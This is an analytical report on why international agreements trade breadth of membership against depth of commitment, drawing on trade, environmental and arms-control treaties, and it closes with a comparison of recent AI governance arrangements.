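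The opponents then questioned whether the agreement had any standing in the WTO. The United States and Brazil had joined them by July, while Singapore and China defended the interim arrangements, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In September, India softened its position by proposing a common set of safeguards that could help bring plurilateral agreements into the WTO framework, according to The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026). It did not withdraw its objections to the two agreements.

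A smaller group has also found a partial substitute for the Appellate Body. The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that 62 WTO members, with 60.4% of world trade, now take appeals in disputes among themselves to a separate pool of ten arbitrators. But a government can avoid a binding ruling by staying out of the scheme and appealing to the Appellate Body, which has nobody to hear the case. The WTO has recorded 25 such "appeals into the void", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

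Smaller groups can escape the deadlock over what to agree, but the full membership still controls whether their agreement becomes part of the WTO. A smaller agreement is also not necessarily deep. A central rule of the electronic commerce agreement bans customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software downloads. All WTO members had promised since 1998 not to charge these duties, and that promise lapsed only on March 30, 2026, two days after the 67 participants acted. The ban therefore requires nothing new compared with the previous 28 years. It could still stop participants from introducing duties in future, but the governments that accepted a permanent ban were probably the least likely to want them.

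### Deep agreements with more ways out

Governments can also make deep commitments in a treaty that lets them suspend those commitments. In *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig examined 587 preferential agreements signed between 1945 and 2009. They scored each agreement's depth by counting how many of 48 provisions it contained, on subjects such as services, investment and technical standards. They also looked for four escape clauses, which allow a government to suspend tariff cuts during a balance-of-payments crisis, protect an industry against a surge of imports, or impose extra duties on goods that are subsidised or sold at unfairly low prices.

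Deeper agreements had more of these escape clauses. Moving from the lowest depth score to the highest raised the probability that an agreement had all four by 63 percentage points. It also lengthened the period for phasing in tariff cuts by about eight years. The pattern was weaker among democracies, which tended to include escape clauses even in shallow agreements. Baccini and colleagues think this is because voters notice tariffs more readily than the duties that escape clauses allow, so elected governments prefer to use those duties to protect industries.

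A depth score based on the text therefore overstates how firmly a deep agreement binds its members. Two agreements that each contain thirty of the provisions would get the same score, even if only one let governments suspend many of its tariff cuts when imports rise.

However, subtracting the escape clauses from the score would be wrong. Governments may accept deep commitments only because they know they can suspend them in an emergency, in which case a treaty without such clauses would have been shallower or would soon have collapsed. Deep agreements also tend to limit how governments use the clauses, for example by capping how long an extra duty may last. Baccini and colleagues cite several studies in which deeper agreements increased trade more than shallow ones did, so the commitments evidently have some effect despite the escape clauses.

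In the same 587 agreements, depth did not rise with the number of members, contrary to an earlier study of regional organisations by Jonathan Slapin and Julia Gray. The African Common Market, for example, scored zero. The number of members and the depth score could be unrelated, so this result is not evidence that additional members make agreements shallower. The score also reflects only what governments promised. The gravity estimates for the GATT and the WTO avoid this problem because they measure trade after governments have used whatever exits the rules allow. But they can't show whether trade fell short because governments broke the rules, found barriers the rules didn't cover, or used escape clauses every member had accepted.

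## Evidence from environmental treaties

Trade records show how much governments changed their behaviour, but most of the long-run figures come from two organisations, the GATT and the WTO. Environmental treaties allow a wider comparison because governments have concluded hundreds of them on very different terms, and many are open to every state. If demanding terms deter states from joining, the most demanding treaties should have the fewest members.

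### Which terms attract members

Bernauer and colleagues tested this on 211 global environmental treaties. They counted how many states had ratified each treaty by 2006, which ranged from 1 to 180, and read the texts to code each design feature as present or absent. A treaty has precise obligations if it sets a quantified target, such as a percentage cut in emissions. Monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement each count as present if the text provides for them in any form. Assistance means money or technology, either for all members or only for developing countries. The researchers first tried finer scales, but many categories were almost empty and the coding became unreliable.

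A negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, estimates how each feature of a treaty is related to its number of ratifications. The model controls for the treaty's subject and for how long it had been open, since older treaties have had more time to gain members. Each feature multiplies the expected number of ratifications by e raised to the feature's coefficient. The coefficient on precise obligations is −0.356, and e^(−0.356) is about 0.70, so a treaty with a quantified target would have about 30% fewer ratifications than a similar treaty without one.

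| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise obligations | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Dispute settlement | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | −34% | Yes |

Treaties with precise obligations receive fewer ratifications, which fits a trade-off between breadth and depth, but the margin of error is wide, from about 4% to 49% fewer. Monitoring and enforcement do not fit this pattern. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more members.

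The researchers can't rule out, however, that most monitoring and enforcement provisions in these treaties are "probably little more than nominal". Their example of enforcement is the Kyoto Protocol's Subsidiary Body for Implementation, a committee that reviews progress but can't punish anyone. States may be indifferent to enforcement clauses because the clauses are weak, in which case the result is little guide to how they would react to strong ones. Depth may also explain some of the negative result for secretariats. The researchers suggest that ambitious treaties are more likely to set up their own secretariat, so states could be avoiding ambitious commitments rather than the secretariat itself.

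The effect of assistance for developing countries is very large, but only about 25 of the treaties offered it. Negotiators also tend to offer aid when they badly need poor countries to join, so some of these treaties would have had many members anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem but could not correct for it. Still, the effect was larger among the poorest countries, as we would expect if the aid itself mattered.

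### A result that changed between drafts

In an earlier working paper, Bernauer and colleagues found no significant effect of precise obligations. The estimate was −0.13, or about 13% fewer ratifications, with a standard error of 0.17. They do not explain the change in either version. The working paper covered one more treaty, divided dispute settlement into three types and included variables for regular meetings and for majority and unanimous voting. But in the published article, they report that the main results hold when they restore the variables for meetings, unanimous voting and the types of dispute settlement. They report no such check for the majority-voting variable, so dropping it could explain part of the change, as could corrections to the coding.

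The published estimate is within the working paper's margin of error, so the two versions don't contradict each other. Precise obligations probably deter some states, but the size of the effect depends on modeling choices on which reasonable researchers could differ.

The working paper also found that treaties with majority voting had about 49% more ratifications, though the result was borderline. This surprised its authors, who had expected states to avoid agreements in which others could outvote them.

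### Do "hard" treaties deter states?

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from the 2013 article, which they helped write. For 162 countries and 220 treaties, they checked whether each country ratified each treaty it had not yet joined, in every year from 1950 to 2000. They call a treaty "hard" if it has at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement.

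In any given year, the odds of ratifying a hard treaty were almost 24% lower than the odds of ratifying a soft one. If a country had a 1% chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty, it would have about an 18% chance of joining within twenty years, compared with about 14% for a hard treaty.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the word "hard" covers features with different effects. The Convention to Combat Desertification counts as hard because it has targets and a dispute procedure, although it has no enforcement. In the 2013 results, targets deter states and dispute procedures attract them. Spilker and Koubi get the same result whether they count a treaty as hard when it has any one of the three features or only when it has all three. They infer that any of the features is enough to deter ratification. But about three-quarters of the treaties in the working paper's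 similar data have quantified targets, so targets alone could produce the result under both definitions.

Separate estimates support this reading, at least for enforcement. In the appendix to *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a later study that apparently uses the same coding, monitoring and enforcement were associated with about 17 to 22% higher odds of ratification. Precise obligations had no significant effect in one version of the model and lowered the odds by about 15% in another.

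The studies also measure different things. Spilker and Koubi estimate how readily states join from year to year, while the 2013 article counts how many had joined by a certain date. A hard treaty could gain members more slowly and still end up with as many.

Spilker and Koubi also found that countries whose constitutions require more than a simple majority of legislators to approve a treaty were less likely to ratify, and that the United States alone did not account for this. States were much more likely to join treaties that many others had already joined. This is the opposite of what the free-riding models predict, although popular treaties may have been easier to accept from the start.

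### The demands that never reached a treaty

A serious problem with all these studies is that their data include only treaties that governments concluded, so they can't show which demands negotiators dropped to reach agreement.

Comparing finished treaties can hide states' resistance to inspections. If diplomats proposed inspections in twenty treaties, important states might object in fifteen of them, and the other states might remove the inspections to keep those states in. In the remaining five, no state might object strongly, so the inspections would stay. A researcher who compared the twenty treaties would then find that those with inspections had as many members as those without, and might conclude that inspections don't deter states, even though resistance to inspections had changed fifteen of the treaties.

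Bernauer and colleagues recognise that their results apply only after negotiations have ended. They argue that if bargaining removed everything contentious, all treaties should attract similar numbers of states, whereas the actual numbers vary enormously. This shows that some contentious terms survive bargaining, but it may still remove many of them. Negotiators could remove the most unpopular demands and still misjudge how legislatures at home would react to the rest. Bernauer and colleagues think they have probably underestimated how much precise obligations deter states, and possibly how much monitoring and enforcement do as well. The comparison of twenty agreements by Downs and colleagues has a related weakness, since it used only treaties in force.

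Another limit is that the 2013 data include only treaties open to all states, which makes the comparison fair but excludes agreements among a closed group. The study therefore provides some evidence of how demanding an open treaty can be without losing members, but not of whether a few states negotiating alone would have accepted stricter terms.

### How the ozone treaty became both broad and deep

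The yes-or-no codes also miss most of what distinguishes one treaty from another. In the 2013 data, the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate have the same code for every feature. The model predicts more ratifications for Montreal (145) than for Kyoto (64) only because Montreal had been open about ten years longer. Yet the parties to Montreal almost eliminated the chemicals it covers, while world greenhouse gas emissions kept rising under Kyoto.

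The ozone agreement began in 1985 with a framework convention that set no reduction targets. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 and covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. It could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Eleven states are a small share of the world's governments, so the consumption threshold mattered more than the number of ratifications.

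The parties met both conditions before the end of 1988. The *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) puts the share of consumption covered by the first 29 countries and the European Community at 83%, one percentage point above Gilligan's figure. The difference is unimportant because UNEP had to estimate consumption for countries that had not reported it.

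The treaty first required members to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level and later to cut it to half that level, according to the treaty text on PacLII, a legal database for the Pacific islands. If all the original members had halved their consumption and other countries had not changed theirs, the world total would have fallen by about 42%. If the other countries had doubled theirs, it would have fallen by about 25%. High coverage made the treaty worthwhile without universal membership, but growth in consumption elsewhere could have offset a good part of the reduction.

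The voting rules favoured strict limits. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018 copy), the halving would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise. If the parties failed to reach consensus, they could also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that bound all of them. Adding new chemicals required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

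The parties soon used this flexibility. Before they first met, UNEP was reporting concerns that the agreed cuts were too small to protect the ozone layer, and it had set up expert panels early to speed up the review. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that by 2011 the treaty's 197 parties had reduced their consumption of ozone-depleting substances by about 98%. Developing countries had reduced theirs by more than 87%.

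### Why reluctant states joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made staying outside the treaty costly. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later restrictions covered exports to non-members and imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more states joined, a country outside the treaty would lose more of its suppliers and customers. The bans also limited leakage, because a manufacturer couldn't move to a non-member and sell CFCs back to its old market. The parties could exempt a country that kept to the treaty's limits without joining.

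Developing countries with low consumption per person had ten more years to meet each limit. Richer members could meanwhile exceed their own production limits, partly to supply those countries, by up to 15% of their 1986 production once the halving took effect. The arrangement fell between a common rule and separate commitments, since all members had to meet the same limits but poorer members had longer to do so. Willing states therefore did not have to accept weaker limits to bring poorer ones in.

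The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that many developing countries stayed out of the treaty at first. China and India wanted help with the cost. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty's trade restrictions had been in the text since 1987 and had not persuaded them alone, so the money seems to have mattered a great deal. Bernauer and colleagues also attribute much of the treaty's wide membership to assistance.

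Substitutes for CFCs made all of this cheaper. A few companies produced most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Some of the 98% reduction might therefore have happened without the treaty. But the treaty also gave companies a reason to invest in alternatives, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction it caused.

The incentive to free-ride was also weaker than in most environmental problems. American officials estimated that the benefits of cutting CFCs, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if the United States acted alone. In the earlier ten-state example of free-riding, this is like lowering a state's cost of acting below the benefit it gets from its own action, so that it would act whatever the others did.

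The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a treaty can gain members and become stricter at the same time. It is weaker evidence for excluding reluctant states at the start, because the founders left the treaty open to every state and worked hard to recruit those that hadn't joined. The trade restrictions, extra time to comply, funding and substitute chemicals all arrived within a few years, so this case alone can't show how much each contributed.

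### Climate targets for some states

The climate treaties began in a similar way. Almost every state joined the Framework Convention of 1992, but it required little beyond reporting. It asked industrialised countries only to aim to return their emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, which were to emit on average 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. Developing countries had no targets, however large their emissions.

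Giving different obligations to different states helped to drive the United States, the largest emitter of the time, away from the Kyoto Protocol, even though it should have made agreement easier. Months before negotiators finished the protocol, the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that set limits for rich countries without also setting new ones for developing countries in the same period. American senators did not want competitors such as China to escape the cost. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

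The United States' refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia considerable leverage. To take effect, the protocol needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had about 36%, so the others couldn't reach the threshold without Russia's 17%. The threshold was meant to protect members from acting alone, but it also allowed Russia to delay the protocol for all of them. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the WTO, and the protocol took effect in 2005.

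Kyoto eventually had more than 190 parties, but most had no emissions target. The countries with binding limits in the first commitment period accounted for only about a quarter of world emissions. Because most governments could ratify without accepting a target, the number of ratifications is weak evidence of whether precise obligations deter states. The count of 109 in the 2013 data also looks too low, since almost 170 governments had ratified by the end of 2006.

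All the countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their first targets, although several had to buy emission credits. Canada, which was far from meeting its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. The compliance record is less impressive than it seems, because emissions in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed along with their heavy industry in the early 1990s, before the protocol existed, so those countries could meet their targets without doing anything. World carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Japan and Russia took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and the countries that took targets produced at most about 15% of world emissions.

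Kyoto was therefore fairly deep on paper for a minority of states, but it changed behaviour much less. It had no trade restrictions to discourage members from leaving or encourage other countries to join. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% of it in the next period, but it could avoid this by leaving or by refusing another target.

### Paris and the position in 2026

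The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each government sets for itself. Every party must submit a new pledge every five years, and each one should go further than the last. The agreement doesn't penalise a government that misses its pledge. It took effect in less than a year and gained 195 parties, which produced nearly all the world's emissions.

Self-set pledges differ from the separate commitments in Gilligan's model, where each state accepts its own cuts in exchange for the others' cuts. Under Paris, a government usually sets its own pledge without getting anything specific in return. It can satisfy the agreement by promising roughly what it had already planned, which would add no depth.

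The outlook has nevertheless improved. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments met all their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under current policies. Forecasts from before the agreement were often well above 3°C. But solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since then, and nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The five-year cycle is also behind schedule. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties, accounting for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035.

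The United States left the Paris Agreement on January 27, 2026, for the second time. That month, its government also announced that it would leave the Framework Convention. President Obama had been able to join Paris without a Senate vote, partly because it contained no binding emissions targets, and later presidents could leave as easily. Paris still has 194 parties, so its breadth has hardly changed, but its coverage has fallen by roughly a tenth of world emissions.

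The remaining members can't use the Paris Agreement to penalize the United States for leaving. The closest thing to a penalty is the European Union's carbon charge, which is separate from the agreement and has applied since January 2026 to imports of a few products, including steel, cement and aluminium. The charge depends on the emissions from making the product and any carbon price already paid, and is the same whether or not the exporting country belongs to the agreement.

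## Inspections in arms control treaties of different sizes

Inspecting weapons is a harder test of the trade-off than monitoring pollution, because inspectors have to enter places that armed forces and companies want to keep secret. Two treaties have inspectors even though each has more than 190 members, so intrusive inspection is possible in a large group. But only treaties between two states have let inspectors examine nuclear weapons that both sides meant to keep.

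| | US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties | Two at signing | Nearly 190 | 193 | About 190, of which over 140 have the Additional Protocol |
| What inspectors may see | Missile bases and, under New START, the number of warheads on a chosen missile | Nothing | Declared stockpiles and chemical plants, and in principle any site | Declared nuclear material and, under the protocol, other sites |
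| How often they went | 1,391 times in 13 years under the INF Treaty; up to 18 times a year for each side under New START | Never | About 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic; no challenge inspections | Roughly 3,000 field checks a year |
| What followed a refusal | The other side retaliated, and the treaty later expired | Nobody has a right of entry to refuse | No state has tested the right to a challenge inspection | Referral to the Security Council and bargaining with the United States |

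### Two parties that inspected each other's missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each could inspect the other's sites at short notice, 20 times a year at first and 10 times a year by the end. International Information Programs, a former US government bureau, counts 851 American inspections and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors. These totals exceed the 185 short-notice visits allowed to each side because inspectors also checked the initial inventories and watched crews destroy the missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each country also let up to 30 of the other's inspectors live outside the gates of a missile plant and check the vehicles that left it.

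When the Soviet Union broke up, six of its successor states had sites open to inspection. Four of them stayed active in the treaty and divided up the visits to American sites. The inspections therefore continued after the number of parties increased, although the new states had inherited the terms and did not have to negotiate them.

The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, so the United States had no right under the treaty to inspect Russian sites when it later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

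New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its predecessor had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START allowed 18, but each could cover more. In ten of them, inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. Both countries used all 18 inspections in the first year.

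The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, blaming the conditions the United States wanted for resuming them. But the National Intelligence Council's *Nuclear Arms Control Takes Back Seat to the War in Ukraine* (2022) judged that Russia was probably reacting to American support for Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia also suspended data exchanges, and the United States then withheld its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. By the end of 2024, the American government could say only that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of that year.

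New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year without verification, but Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally replied. American officials wanted a new treaty to cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to negotiate at that stage and said the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first.

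In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), sets no limits and requires no inspections. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the statement set no deadline or format for the talks.

With only two parties, deep inspections were easier to agree on, but they depended on a single relationship. When Russia refused entry, all inspections under the treaty stopped. In a treaty with many members, inspections elsewhere would continue if one member refused.

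### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but does not require them to admit inspectors. A state that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's role until 1992.

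In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to one another. They visited civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, but the arrangement broke down before any visits to Russia's military laboratories. Biological inspections failed even among three states, so the number of parties can't have been the only obstacle.

From 1995, a group open to all members of the convention negotiated a protocol on verification. By 2001 its chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant sites, receive a limited number of randomly chosen visits, and accept investigations if other states accused them of cheating.

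The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. It also argued that visits might expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets, and feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted to abolish. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed.

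The need for consensus explains some of this. Negotiators had narrowed the visits to satisfy reluctant governments, including the United States, which then complained that the inspections would be ineffective. But the United States also raised the decisive objection, and any small group worth forming would have included it, because it was the world's leading military power and had the largest biotechnology industry.

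### Inspecting the chemical industry almost everywhere

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors and nearly universal membership. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Members had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while staff from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants and compare what they find with governments' declarations.

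Any member can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and that state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country and can then delay their entry to the site for up to 108 hours. It can also cover sensitive equipment and restrict which rooms they enter, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address their concerns in other ways.

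No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did so might have to reveal intelligence, and an inspection that found nothing would seem to clear the accused state. The accused state could also demand an inspection in return. When 45 states wanted answers from Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, they sent written questions instead. New START avoided some of these problems by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections, so neither had to accuse the other before sending inspectors.

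Syria's case shows how much a broad treaty can depend on a few powerful states. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus. The United States was threatening to bomb it, and Russia helped negotiate the terms. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme and used chemical weapons again. Even then, no member requested a challenge inspection. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

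### Nuclear safeguards and the Additional Protocol

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 places its heaviest inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons. All such members must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to accept safeguards, although they have voluntarily opened some civilian sites.

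*Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) describes the original inspections as weak, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to arrange their timing, frequency and scope with each government. Iraq employed seven thousand people in a secret weapons programme that Western inspectors missed for nearly a decade. After the programme's discovery in 1991, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples.

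The protocol is optional. Most NPT members have accepted it since 1997, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, among others, have not. Iran has applied it without ratifying it, most recently under a 2015 deal with six major powers. That deal also let inspectors monitor key equipment continuously. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

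North Korea refused even the older inspections. When the IAEA demanded access in 1993 to two sites it suspected of holding nuclear waste, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and the agency referred the matter to the Security Council. The United States then negotiated a separate agreement, offering fuel oil and two reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

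### Extra deals for states that find a treaty costly

Verdier explains why the nuclear powers would combine a treaty for everyone with separate deals for particular countries. In his model, the nuclear powers act as one and offer a bargain to pairs of rival countries. If only one country in a pair builds nuclear weapons, it gains z from its advantage over the other but pays a building cost of c. The stronger the rivalry, the larger z is. The nuclear powers can offer a reward for joining, impose a penalty d for staying out and punish members that they catch cheating. The chance that a cheat escapes detection is q. A country will join and comply if

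reward = z − c − d

punishment for cheating = (z − c) × q/(1 − q) + d

Suppose z is 10, c is 4 and d is 2. The country needs a reward of 4. If half of all cheats escape, the punishment must be 8, but if nine-tenths escape, it must be 56. Good inspections therefore allow much milder punishments to deter cheating. Raising the penalty for staying out from 2 to 4 would halve the necessary reward but, if half of all cheats escape, raise the necessary punishment from 8 to 10. Verdier attributes this to the higher penalty bringing in states with more to gain from cheating.

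Countries need different rewards to join, so the nuclear powers face a choice between one treaty and many bilateral deals. In an invented example with ten countries, the first needs a reward of 1, the second 2 and so on up to 10, and each negotiation costs 2.5. A single treaty would have to give all ten countries the reward that the most reluctant one needs, at a total cost of 102.5. Ten bilateral deals would cost 80. The cheapest way to include everyone is a treaty with a reward of 3 for each of the first three countries and separate deals for the other seven, which costs 78 in total. If each member is worth 11 to the nuclear powers, they would leave out the last two countries, which would cost 11.5 and 12.5 to include.

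Verdier finds a similar pattern in the NPT. Mexico and Senegal joined on the treaty's terms alone, while countries such as South Korea also needed American protection and pressure. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

He tested the argument against the dates when countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, a country in a long-running rivalry with a neighbour was 41% less likely to ratify than a similar country without one. A superpower's promise of defence raised the ratification rate by 71%. But these results appeared only after he controlled for membership of the Rio Pact, an alliance between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members were slower to ratify the treaty. He has no ready explanation for their delay. One possibility is that many Latin American governments already had their own treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region.

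Countries also joined at about half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when nuclear suppliers were divided and inspections were weak. Verdier thinks that stronger controls and monitoring then brought in more members, which would contradict the idea that intrusive inspection keeps states away. The timing only partly supports him, since South Africa and Argentina, for example, joined before the Additional Protocol existed. The end of the Cold War was also changing many governments' calculations.

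Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, extend the argument to other fields. A uniform agreement gives most members more than it would have taken to get them to join, and Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Bilateral deals avoid the excess but multiply the work of negotiating and maintaining agreements. Thompson and Verdier therefore expect a single treaty where negotiation takes a lot of work and countries need similar incentives, and bilateral deals where negotiation takes little work and the incentives differ. Where negotiation takes a lot of work and countries need very different incentives, they expect a mixture of the two and more states to be left out.

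They conclude that the uniform part of a regime will usually be shallow, because separate deals are an easier way to get more from reluctant states. A uniform agreement can be both broad and deep only if compliance is about equally hard for nearly all states. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be an example, since most governments had no chemical weapons to give up.

### Why states accepted inspectors

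Nuclear safeguards needed separate commitments for the five nuclear powers, which would hardly have joined a treaty that treated their arsenals like everyone else's. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives all members the same basic duties. The United States still made exceptions for itself in a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country.

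Chemical weapons were losing military value, which made a common rule easier to accept. The United States Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's ageing stockpile in 1985, years before the convention, so destroying those weapons was not a very deep commitment for the United States. Opening private industry to international inspectors was a much larger change. By contrast, the two countries with inspected missile forces still relied on them heavily. Low military value doesn't guarantee inspections either. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 but still rejected the verification protocol.

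Protecting secrets seems to have mattered in every case where inspections worked. Governments and chemical companies held trial inspections at real plants before they settled the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the final text includes detailed protections for confidential information. Brazil reached a similar compromise with the IAEA in 2004, letting inspectors check a uranium enrichment plant but keeping parts of its centrifuges covered. Such methods are harder to apply in biology, where the microbe or production process that inspectors need to examine may itself be the secret.

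Chemical companies also had a commercial reason to support inspections. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, so American firms would have lost business if the United States had stayed out. Drug companies had no comparable reason to accept the biological protocol.

It also helped when large states went first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. That agreement never took effect, but the two countries' weapons later made up more than nine-tenths of the stockpiles members declared under the convention. By then they had also been inspecting each other's missiles for several years. In 1967, President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to safeguards inspectors, partly because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage.

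The nuclear powers never accepted the full inspections that they asked of others. They could offer protection, fuel and technology to states that agreed to inspections, and threaten to withhold these benefits from states that refused. Such incentives work much less well when the states most in need of inspection are the large powers, as they would be with frontier AI.

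## How broad and how deep AI agreements have been so far

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, brought the trade-off between breadth and depth into the study of AI governance. They asked whether one international body should govern AI or many should share the work. A central body is useful mainly if it is powerful, but a powerful body needs strong commitments, which some states won't give. They concluded that a central body would probably have to "restrict membership to have teeth, or lose its teeth to have wide participation". They expected the problem to be acute for AI because the leading AI states had already resisted rules on landmines and cyberwarfare.

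Their main historical case is the Paris Agreement, where avoiding a vote in the United States Senate meant lighter duties for every party, not only the United States. Their other climate case is the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a small group led by the United States. Some scholars credit it with getting around the deadlock in the UN talks and securing promises from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

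Neither case isolates the effect of the number of members. A climate treaty between the United States and one other country would still have had to pass the same Senate. The Asia-Pacific Partnership was small, but its commitments weren't binding, so it is weak evidence that small groups make deeper commitments. Cihon and colleagues also use trade talks to show how slow large bodies can be. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, 125 parties took 91 months, about eleven times as long, but agreed on a larger cut of 38%.

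They are also less pessimistic than their conclusion suggests. They note that the trade and ozone agreements gained members and became stricter, and they see promise in a proposal to divide the rules on military AI into several treaties. A powerful state could then accept testing standards for autonomous weapons, for example, without accepting limits on their use.

### Seven arrangements on one scale

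In 2020 governments had agreed on little about AI beyond principles, but they have since created enough arrangements to compare. The table lists the main ones from the fewest parties to the most, counting the European Union's members individually for the Council of Europe convention. The steps, from joint statements (1) to limits on training (6), describe depth on paper.

| Arrangement | Parties | Frontier developers covered | Strongest duty | Monitoring | Legal force |
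|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | 2 | Nearly all | Warn the other side of serious incidents (step 2 at most) | None | Political promise |
| G7 reporting framework | 7 and the EU | Those that choose to report | Companies answer a questionnaire (step 2) | The OECD publishes the answers | Voluntary |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 9 and the EU | American but not Chinese | None beyond shared aims (step 1) | None | Voluntary |
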